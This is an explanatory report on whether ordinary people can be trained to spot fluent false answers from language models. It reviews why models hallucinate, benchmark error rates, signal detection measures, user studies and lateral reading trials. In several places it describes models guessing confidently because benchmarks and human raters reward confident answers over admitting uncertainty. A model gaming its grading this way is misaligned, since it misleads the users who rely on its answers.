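# Can ordinary people be trained to detect plausible but false model output?

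## Fluent false answers and how detection is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write some false statements, and these usually read as well as the true ones. People call made-up content, such as a court case that never happened or a book nobody wrote, a "hallucination". This report uses the broader term *fluent model error* for any false statement by a language model that reads as well as a true one, including falsehoods that started with a person. For example, *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts how Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

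Most people who ask a chatbot a question are not experts on the subject. One proposed way to help them spot false answers is training. A course might teach them to check other sources, explain how models go wrong, or have them practice on real mistakes. To judge whether such training works, we need to know what kind of error people face and what would count as getting better at spotting it.

### Why models produce them

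*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of the causes with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of language from a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns, and models rarely misspell, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, or never, the model has little or nothing to separate the right date from the 364 wrong ones, though it has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like.

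Kalai and colleagues formalize this by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that can write valid statements can also sort them, since one can call a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write badly, and its error rate at writing is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, apart from small correction terms. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. The result also covers facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of pretraining.

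The paper's example is Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Each reply was a valid date in the requested format, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

*PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that do not exist, cites earlier work showing that the less often a concept appears in a model's training text, the more often the model fabricates information about it. Medicine and law are full of rare terms, and people ask models about these subjects because they lack the expertise themselves, so the errors tend to cluster where readers are least able to notice them.

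None of this proves that a finished product must make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. Companies tune their models further after pretraining, often to reduce errors, yet confident guessing survives. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers grade models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a related pressure from human raters. Companies use people's preferences between answers to adjust a model, and raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one.

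### The missing warning signs

Much of what teachers tell people about judging information relies on clues about who produced it and why. A scam email may have odd spelling, come from a strange address and urge the reader to hurry. A partisan website has an owner and a cause, and finding out who runs it helps a reader judge how far to trust it.

A chatbot's false answer has almost none of these cues. Shao points out that there is no intent to deceive behind it, and no identifiable author or agenda. The company that made the model is identifiable, but its model produces true answers too. Knowing that an answer came from Gemini may help a reader judge how much to trust Gemini in general, but it doesn't help them separate a false sentence from the true ones around it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, observe that current models are fluent by default,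 so fluency no longer helps distinguish true answers from false ones, and that a confidently stated error gives the reader no cue to check.

For that reason Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors and count answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe" separately. They also divide confident errors by whether rewording the question produces the right answer. Sometimes it does, so the model had the information but failed to use it. In other cases no phrasing they tried worked. A reader who asks twice in different words might therefore catch some errors when the answers contradict each other, but two matching answers are only weak evidence that the answer is right.

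As models get better at admitting uncertainty, Kim and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be mostly confident ones. A reader trained to look for hedging would then miss most of them.

A polished tone may or may not make people more likely to believe a false answer. Shao describes the claim that hallucinations are persuasive as speculative and asks for experiments.

### How often leading models guess

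The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis has a benchmark for false answers called AA-Omniscience, described in Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The questions have short, exact answers, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert in the field should know. The model has no web search or other tools, and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

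The figure that gets quoted is the "hallucination rate", and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or declining to answer, among the questions it did not get right.

By this measure, guessing is still common in late 2026, and leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

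The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that most of what the model writes is false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, so it gave false answers to a little under 5% of all the questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, a 50% hallucination rate and the firm's net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) imply about 65% right and 17% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in five of the answers Opus 5.5 gave were false, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon, on expert questions with no search allowed.

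These rates also change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on an older set of questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rates also depend heavily on what is counted. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same afternoon. The gap between 2% and 51% shows that the two firms are measuring different things. Neither figure is the chance that an answer to an everyday question is false.

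The evidence is rough, but false answers are frequent enough to matter. Even on a test built to be hard, though, the leading models' answers are more often true than false. A course that taught people to distrust everything would catch the errors but also make them reject a great deal of good information. Any fair test of training therefore has to measure how often people reject true answers as well as how often they catch false ones.

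### Four outcomes and two numbers

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study the senses, for example how well someone hears a faint tone in noise. It suits this problem because it separates how well a person tells two things apart from how inclined they are to give one answer or the other. Here the "signal" is an error. An answer may be true or false, and a reader may accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes.

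| | Reader rejects the answer | Reader accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is false** | Hit | Miss |
| **The answer is true** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Two proportions sum up the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of false answers that the reader rejects. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of true answers that the reader rejects. The misses and the correct acceptances are just what is left over. From H and FA come the two measures, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for exactly this task of checking AI output:

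d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Each answer leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion. False answers arouse slightly more suspicion on average than true ones, but the two distributions of suspicion overlap. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), or *discernment*. When d′ is zero, the reader can't tell true answers from false ones. Fluent errors are hard to detect because good prose reduces this distance.

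The reader also has to draw a line somewhere and reject whatever arouses more suspicion than that. This line is the *response criterion*, and c gives its distance from the midpoint between the humps. When c is positive, the reader needs a lot of suspicion before rejecting anything. When it is negative, the reader rejects readily. Someone can slide the line up and down all day without moving the humps an inch, and that is the difference between general doubt and discernment. (The formulas assume that the humps have the same width. Where they don't, a shift in the line can show up as a small change in d′.)

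Misinformation studies often treat true items as the signal, as both *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* and *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* do. A "hit" then means believing something true, and a "false alarm" means believing something false. Treating false items as the signal instead leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so a negative c can mean a suspicious reader in one paper and a trusting one in another.

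Short tests also cause a problem, because someone who catches all four errors on a quiz has a hit rate of 100%, and z of 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. Four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. The score is still rough with so few items, so the paper recommends pooling several tasks.

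### Two classes that both reject more false answers

Suppose two classes, North and South, take different courses on chatbots. Every student judges 100 answers, 50 false and 50 true, before and after the course. The numbers below are invented, and each row describes a typical student.

| | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, before | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.84 | 0.42 |
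| North, after | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| South, after | 35 of 50 (70%) | 19 of 50 (38%) | 0.83 | −0.11 |

Both classes now catch 35 false answers, up from 25. If the test had contained only false answers, the two courses would look equally good, and both teachers could report that their students had become 40% better at spotting chatbot errors.

North and South differ in how often they reject true answers. North rejects no more of them than before, so z(FA) stays at −0.842 while z(H) rises from 0 to 0.524, and d′ increases from 0.84 to 1.37. North's students have become better at telling false answers from true ones. South rejects nearly twice as many true answers as before, so its z(FA) rises to −0.305. This cancels the gain in hits, and d′ ends up where it began. Only c has changed, because South's students have become more suspicious of all chatbot answers, whether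 true or false.

Plain accuracy would partly hide this. On the test, where half the answers were false, South goes from 65 correct judgements out of 100 to 66, which looks harmless and even slightly encouraging. If only one answer in ten were false in daily use, an untrained student would judge 77% of answers correctly, a North student 79%, and a South student 63%, so the South course would leave students clearly worse at judging answers outside the classroom.

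*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, where studies usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the machine. In its hypothetical example, two forensic analysts use different AI systems to search for suspects and get results that look identical, although one system has changed how much evidence its user requires. Researchers have long disputed whether prebunking, which warns people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it, produces classes like North or classes like South.

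It doesn't follow that doubt is always a mistake. The best place for the line depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a reader should reject an answer when the evidence against it, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

(share of true answers ÷ share of false answers) × (stakes when the answer is true ÷ stakes when it is false)

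The stakes are what the reader gains by judging correctly plus what they lose by judging wrongly. If one answer in twenty is false and the stakes are equal, the threshold is 19, so the reader should reject an answer only if their impression is at least 19 times as likely to come from a false answer as from a true one. If the question is about a drug dose, and letting an error through matters a hundred times as much as wrongly rejecting a sound answer, the threshold drops to 0.19 and slight suspicion is enough to reject. A course that moved people's criterion towards the right place for their situation would be useful, but it wouldn't have taught them to recognise a false answer, and researchers should not report it as if it had.

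### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Research on how people work with AI calls a miss *over-reliance*, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and a false alarm *under-reliance*, which means rejecting an answer when it is right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that people who trust a system too much fail to notice its faulty outputs, while people who trust it too little, or have too much confidence in themselves, override accurate ones. It lists training as one way to improve human oversight, but notes that the benefits of such measures look inconsistent.

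A report that training "reduced over-reliance" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the change in under-reliance. The South class cut its over-reliance from 50% to 30% of false answers, but its under-reliance rose from 20% to 38% of true ones. A fall in over-reliance shows better discernment only if there is no matching rise in under-reliance.

How much a shift towards accepting or rejecting advice hurts depends on whether the person or the machine is more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models taking a machine's advice as a signal detection task and finds that it is best to lean neither way when the two are about equally accurate. Leaning towards acceptance improves results when the machine is more accurate, but can worsen them when the person is. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject will often be less accurate than the machine, so blanket suspicion will often worsen their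 results.

### Reading a training trial

An *effect size* (d, or g with a correction for small samples) is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If trained students average 14 points on a test, untrained students average 12 and the spread is 4, then d is 0.5, and about 69% of the trained students score above the untrained average, assuming scores follow a bell curve. This is a different measure from d′, which compares how people judge two kinds of answer. Any flaw in the underlying score also affects the effect size, so a d of 0.5 for "false answers rejected" could come from either North or South.

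*Randomization* means assigning the training by chance, so that keener or better-informed people don't end up concentrated in one group. Online experiments usually randomize individuals. School trials often have to assign whole classes, and because classmates share a teacher and talk to each other, they provide less information than the same number of unconnected people. With 400 pupils in 16 equal classes, and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between classes, a trial provides about as much information as one with 118 independent pupils.

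*Transfer* is improvement on material or tasks that people did not practise in training. For instance, someone who has learned to spot invented book titles may or may not be better at spotting a wrong drug dose.

*Durability* is how much of an effect remains after a delay. To measure it, researchers have to retest people days, weeks or months after the lesson, preferably using new questions and including the untrained group.

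## How well untrained people spot false model answers

Untrained people miss a lot of chatbot errors in two kinds of study. In the first, researchers show people model answers and ask how accurate each one is. In the second, they give people a quiz, a puzzle or a medical scenario along with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, and record what people do with its answers. A course on spotting errors has to improve on these results.

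### Rating answers for accuracy

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested 419 untrained American adults on answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers had the model write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one true, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a blatant fabrication. One question was what colour the sun looks from space. The true answer was white, the subtle fabrication was pale violet, and the blatant one was neon green, with a claim that space agencies keep this secret. Each person rated 18 answers, six of each type, for accuracy on a five-point scale.

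People recognised 72% of the true answers, 53% of the badly false ones and 29% of the slightly false ones. Their average ratings were in the right order (3.99 for true answers, 3.21 for slightly false and 2.43 for badly false), but the average for slightly false answers was still on the accurate side of the scale. The 28% of true answers that people failed to recognise may include some they rated in the middle of the scale, so the false-alarm rate could be lower.

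About half of the participants also saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. They caught 32% of the slightly false answers, against 25% without the warning, and 57% of the badly false ones, against 48%. Their ratings of true answers were almost the same (4.00 against 3.98), so the warning seems to have helped people tell true answers from false ones, and not just made them more doubtful. The improvement was small, though, and other trials of warnings have had weaker results.

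GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, ran a similar test in February 2026 with 599 American adults and answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants rated true answers about 0.82 points more accurate than false ones on a five-point scale. In the 2024 experiment, the gap was 0.78 points for slightly false answers and 1.56 for badly false ones. The newer models' false answers were therefore about as hard to tell from true ones as GPT-3.5's slightly false answers. The comparison is loose because the questions and the instructions used to produce the errors were different.

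Most participants in the 2026 experiment also saw some refusals, in which the model replied that it could not answer. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. People with a strong need for closure, who like definite answers and dislike ambiguity, were worse at telling true from false. Their accuracy gap was 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a weak need for closure. Participants did not rate the answers of a model that sometimes refused as any more accurate than those of a model that never refused.

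Both experiments used false answers created for the study, which may be easier or harder to spot than the errors people meet in ordinary use. People's own accounts of how they notice errors aren't encouraging. In the 2024 experiment, 71% of participants mentioned claims they couldn't verify, and 58% mentioned errors of logic. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of users, found that 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% had come across one. Of those, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. But people can only describe the errors they noticed, and neither logic nor writing quality would reveal an invented birthday in a well-written sentence.

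People's judgments can also shift during a long test. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants judged news texts written by people and by six language models. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 it fell and they increasingly called everything fake. This growing tendency to answer "fake" is a change in response criterion, and researchers running a long test of a training course could easily mistake it for an effect of the course.

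### Using answers to get something done

Asking people to rate accuracy reminds them that an answer might be wrong, which ordinary use of a chatbot rarely does. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) cite research on cooperative conversation in which people seldom questioned whether what they heard was true unless something prompted them. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and fail to find the error.

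In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students at Clemson University and the US military academy at West Point a hard 30-question multiple-choice quiz. Some had no help, and the rest had a simulated chatbot that was right on 21 questions and wrong on nine. When asked who designed Hearst Castle, it might correctly name the architect Julia Morgan or give a fictitious answer, a penniless Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni. Each false answer matched one of the four options, so the researchers could see who had fallen for it.

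The chatbot used either a neutral tone or a polite one that added phrases such as "with respect". Pak and colleagues report slightly better sensitivity with the polite version (0.80 against 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and a more cautious criterion for accepting answers. These scores probably overstate how well the students told true answers from false ones. The published quiz results are consistent only if the hit and false-alarm rates are shares of all 30 questions, rather than of the 21 true and nine false answers separately. If so, students accepted about 83% of the neutral chatbot's false answers and 67% of the polite one's.

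The chatbot still helped the students a great deal. Those without it got 39% of the questions right, and those with it got 68% or 69%. Anyone who followed it every time would have scored 70%, so the students' efforts to pick out its wrong answers gained them nothing overall. Training that only made them warier would have lowered their scores.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made the chatbot give wrong answers much more often. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

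In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny.

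The evidence doesn't fully support the name. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some of the 79.8% would have made the same mistake without it. Others may have thought about the answer and agreed with it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people, because it is measured against a group that worked without the chatbot.

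Both studies can be put into the terms of signal detection, treating a false answer as the thing to catch:

| | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues, neutral chatbot | 17% | 9% | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| Pak and colleagues, polite chatbot | 33% | 11% | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20% | 7% | 0.62 | 1.14 |

These values are rough because they come from group averages and, for the quiz, depend on how the rates above are read. In all of them, though, discernment was poor and people needed a lot of suspicion before they rejected anything.

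### When "I don't know" was an option

Sometimes the sensible response to a doubtful answer is to give no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because little online text mentions such things. The chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

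The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the results most readers will have seen. With a chatbot's advice, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. These figures are right, but they come from different experiments. The "I don't know" figures are from the second experiment, the accuracy figures pool three later ones, and only one experiment measured confidence. Across the five experiments, the share of "I don't know" answers ranged from 17% to 44% without the chatbot and was never above 6% with it when no money was at stake. It made little difference whether people had to ask for the chatbot's answer or it appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results.

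People got fewer questions right with the chatbot. If they had used it only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have made more mistakes but got just as many questions right. So some of them must have given up a correct answer or never tried to remember one.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the chatbot was nearly always wrong. The chatbot was unreliable, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Most people are used to chatbots that are usually right, and when the researchers tried GPT-5.5 and two other leading models on the same questions, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the rest. The accuracy figures show how much damage a bad chatbot does when people treat it like a good one. The researchers say that how people would behave with a chatbot that rarely makes errors remains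 untested.

Medicine gives a more realistic case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,300 people scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use a language model or their usual sources. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, those with a model made no better decisions than the others, although the models did well on medical tests by themselves. Replies often mixed good and bad advice, and users struggled to tell which was which. But users also left out information the models needed, and small changes in wording produced very different replies.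 The result therefore measures the whole conversation, and we can't tell from it how many false statements people would have caught.

### Why the errors get through

A common explanation is that people take fluency as a sign of truth, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to respond. The 2024 rating experiment fits the fluency explanation, since people caught far more of the errors that came with strange talk of secrets. But the stranger answers were also further from the truth, so it is hard to tell which difference people noticed. None of these experiments gave some people a polished false answer and others the same falsehood in clumsy prose. Marcoccia and colleagues also list trust in AI and the ease of committing to a ready-made answer as rival explanations.

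There is some evidence about what happens in the brain when a reader misses an error. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded the brain activity of 27 people with scalp electrodes (EEG). Each person looked at a picture for six seconds, read a model's description of it one word at a time and then said whether the two matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error.

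When people caught the error, their brains responded more strongly to the false word than to true words. Some of the difference appeared within about a tenth of a second, in signals that researchers associate with attention, and some came more than half a second later, when readers reconsider what they have read. When people missed the error, none of the measured responses differed significantly between the false word and true words. A program trained on the recordings could distinguish caught errors from true words very well, but it did little better than guessing with missed errors.

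This evidence is weaker than it looks because each person missed only about seven false sentences, so the averages are noisy. Zhu and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only medium-to-large differences. One signal that usually grows when a word doesn't fit its context also did not differ significantly between caught and missed errors, so readers may still register a faint mismatch when they miss an error. Even so, the study gives little support to the idea that people sense something wrong in a fluent error and then ignore the feeling. Training people to trust their unease would not help much with errors that cause them none.

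The same experiment also suggests, unsurprisingly, that people find errors more easily when they already have the facts. Its participants had just seen the picture that proved each sentence right or wrong, and they caught between 86% and 91% of the errors, depending on the type. In the general-knowledge experiment, people caught 29% of the subtle errors, though the tasks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

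Having an answer also makes people more confident. In the puzzle experiments, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. When Shaw and Nave had people rate their confidence on each puzzle, the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was set to give right or wrong answers. A reader who double-checks only the answers that feel doubtful would therefore miss many errors. Pak and colleagues found that students with a chatbot rated their own knowledge of the topic higher than students without one, even before the chatbot replied. The students with the chatbot were also getting more questions right and seeing their results as they went, which may explain some of the difference.

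### What incentives changed

If people miss errors because they aren't trying, paying them to be accurate should help. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share of wrong answers they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, while the share of right answers they rejected fell from 12.4% to 7.8%. Discernment (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, and the bias toward accepting answers (c) fell only from 1.0 to 0.8, so most of the improvement was in discernment. This gain is larger than many courses could be expected to produce, and it involved no teaching about AI. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the improvement.

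Even with payment and feedback, participants solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when their chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. They also fell short of the level of a reliable chatbot.

Financial incentives helped less with the film questions. In their last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". When the chatbot was available, the incentives raised accuracy from 7–11% to 14–17% but hardly changed confidence. Paid participants who could choose whether to consult the chatbot did so slightly less often. "I don't know" answers rose from 1–2% to 2–8%, still far below the 21–41% among paid participants without a chatbot.

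The stakes were small in both studies, so the difference probably lies in what people could do with the extra effort. Someone who thinks harder about the bat-and-ball puzzle can find the right price, but effort won't help them recall the colour of a cartoon turtle they never noticed. Payment and feedback raised people's unaided score on the puzzles by more than 20 percentage points, whereas payment barely changed unaided accuracy on the film questions in two of the three experiments.

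Paid participants could have avoided losing money by writing "I don't know" for all six questions. At the reported rates, they would instead have lost between 36 and 39 cents with the chatbot and between 3 and 8 cents without it.

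## What lateral reading is and what its trials found

A reader who never knew a fact needs to look it up, because trying harder won't supply it. Lateral reading is a quick way to do this. A reader who reaches an unfamiliar page leaves it to find out what other sources say about it or its claims. The name comes from the browser tabs that open side by side across the screen. Staying on one page and reading down it is called "vertical reading". Researchers developed the method for websites, and the trials below used websites, social media posts and news stories, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbot answers.

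### The method step by step

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) worked out the method by watching professional fact checkers. One of them, called Checker A, had to judge a minimumwage.com article that argued higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. Checker A found that Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created the site, which looks like the work of independent researchers.

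1. Stop before reading. She looked at the article for six seconds.
2. Leave the page. The "About" tab named the site's owner as the Employment Policies Institute, so she opened the institute's own site in a new tab. She found its description of itself as a non-profit research organization "profoundly not helpful".
3. Search for the source. She typed the institute's name into Google.
4. Compare the results. She read the short extracts under the links, skipped the first four results and opened an entry that called the institute a front group. She then followed a citation to a National Public Radio story and searched it for the institute's name, to see whether it backed the entry up.
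5. Return to the page, or give up on it. After a little over two minutes she went back to minimumwage.com, now knowing who was behind it.

If the source turns out to be poor, the reader can stop reading it. Wineburg calls this "critically ignoring" a site (Andrews, 2022, *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*).

Checker A searched for the organization behind the page, but a reader can also search for the claim. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) includes both in its definition of lateral reading. The reader may look for an existing fact-check, the original source of the information, or more about the people making the claim. The choice between source and claim matters because searching for a false claim can lead to more pages that repeat it.

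### The fact checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew compared ten fact checkers from news and fact-checking organizations, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. They included historians because historians are trained to ask who wrote a document and why. Everyone worked on live websites, could open any other page and explained their thinking aloud. Each task had a time limit of five or ten minutes.

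In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American doctors' groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. It has an estimated 200 to 500 members, and a former head of the US National Institutes of Health accused it of quoting his book out of context. Another task was to judge minimumwage.com. In a third, participants had to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine California pupils who sued over teachers' job protections. (It was a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, David Welch.)

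| Average score | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| The Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| minimumwage.com (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Who paid for the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact checker judged the Academy's site more reliable than the College's. Historians often said that both were reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College's. The fact checkers' correct judgments of both sites are good evidence of discernment, because someone who distrusted everything would have misjudged the Academy's site.

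The fact checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. Nine of the 25 students never left it. Students praised its layout, its lack of advertising and its .org address, and seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the bottom of the article. Most of those references were to real journals, but a reader couldn't learn from them what kind of group had written the article.

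The fact checkers weren't always the fastest group. On the lawsuit question the students were the fastest, at 1 minute 42 seconds, and the fact checkers the slowest, at 2 minutes 8 seconds. One student took Welch's name from a website run by a teachers' union, an opponent in the dispute, and stopped there. A fact checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the results page before clicking on anything, a habit Wineburg and McGrew called "click restraint". The fact checker passed over sites belonging to either side and confirmed the name in two places.

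Readers who leave the page also need some skill at searching. One historian tried to look up minimumwage.com by typing only the name, with a space in it. The first page of results came entirely from the organization she was investigating. She added "conservative?", got another page of useless results and went back to reading the site.

The study shows what skilled people do, but not that the method explains all of their success. Fact checkers also knew a lot about which outlets are reliable and which have a political slant, and a few hours of lessons may not teach that. The groups were small, and Wineburg and McGrew accept that small samples can exaggerate differences. Researchers had to teach the method to ordinary people to find out whether it helped them.

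### What checklists miss

Schools and libraries have usually taught checklists instead of lateral reading. A typical guide lists 10 to 30 questions for students to ask about a page. One well-known checklist is the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). Students check for a date, a named author, references, contact details and a respectable web address.

Whoever made the page controls most of these features. The Employment Policies Institute had a .org address, charitable status and a bland "About" page, so it would have done well on many checklists. In Education Week (2023), Wineburg gave another example, the International Life Sciences Institute, which describes itself as a non-profit working to improve health. Readers could not learn from its website that the confectionery company Mars had left because it didn't want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies",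 or that Coca-Cola had left too. Wineburg and McGrew suggest that checklists could make students easier to fool, though their study did not test this.

Checklists can also lead readers to distrust reliable sources. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues included a lesson on this in the US school trial they report in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*. Teachers showed the class the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a .com address, a plain design and bright red links asking for donations, all of which might put a careful student off. Students then searched for the charity and found that independent evaluators rate it highly. The class next looked at a post by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with 280,000 followers. It looked authoritative, but a search turned up repeated warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration about his health claims. Students who took in both examples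 would have learned to trust some sources more and others less, as better discernment requires.

### The US school district trial

The lesson belonged to a curriculum called Civic Online Reasoning. Wineburg's group first tried it on 441 students in a California school district, without a control group. According to the Stanford History Education Group's *Civic Online Reasoning*, the gains were modest. The group decided to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly and devoted more of the lessons to lateral reading.

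The main trial took place in spring 2019 in a required government course in a large Midwestern school district. Teachers attended training and then gave six lessons over three months. The lessons lasted 50 minutes according to Andrews and an hour according to some other accounts, so students had five or six hours of teaching. The trial compared 271 students in these classes with 228 in classes that followed the usual curriculum.

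The safest description of the study is a controlled comparison of whole classes, probably randomized, because accounts differ on how classes were assigned to groups. The abstract of the Wineburg and colleagues paper describes both a "matched/control design" and a "cluster-randomized" analysis. The research group's own summary, also titled *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, uses only the second term. Andrews, writing for Stanford, calls the study a randomized experiment, while Wineburg calls it a "treatment-control study" in Education Week. These descriptions could all be true, since researchers sometimes pair similar classes or schools and then randomly choose one of each pair. But a matched comparison can also involve no randomization, and none of these accounts explains how the assignment was decided.

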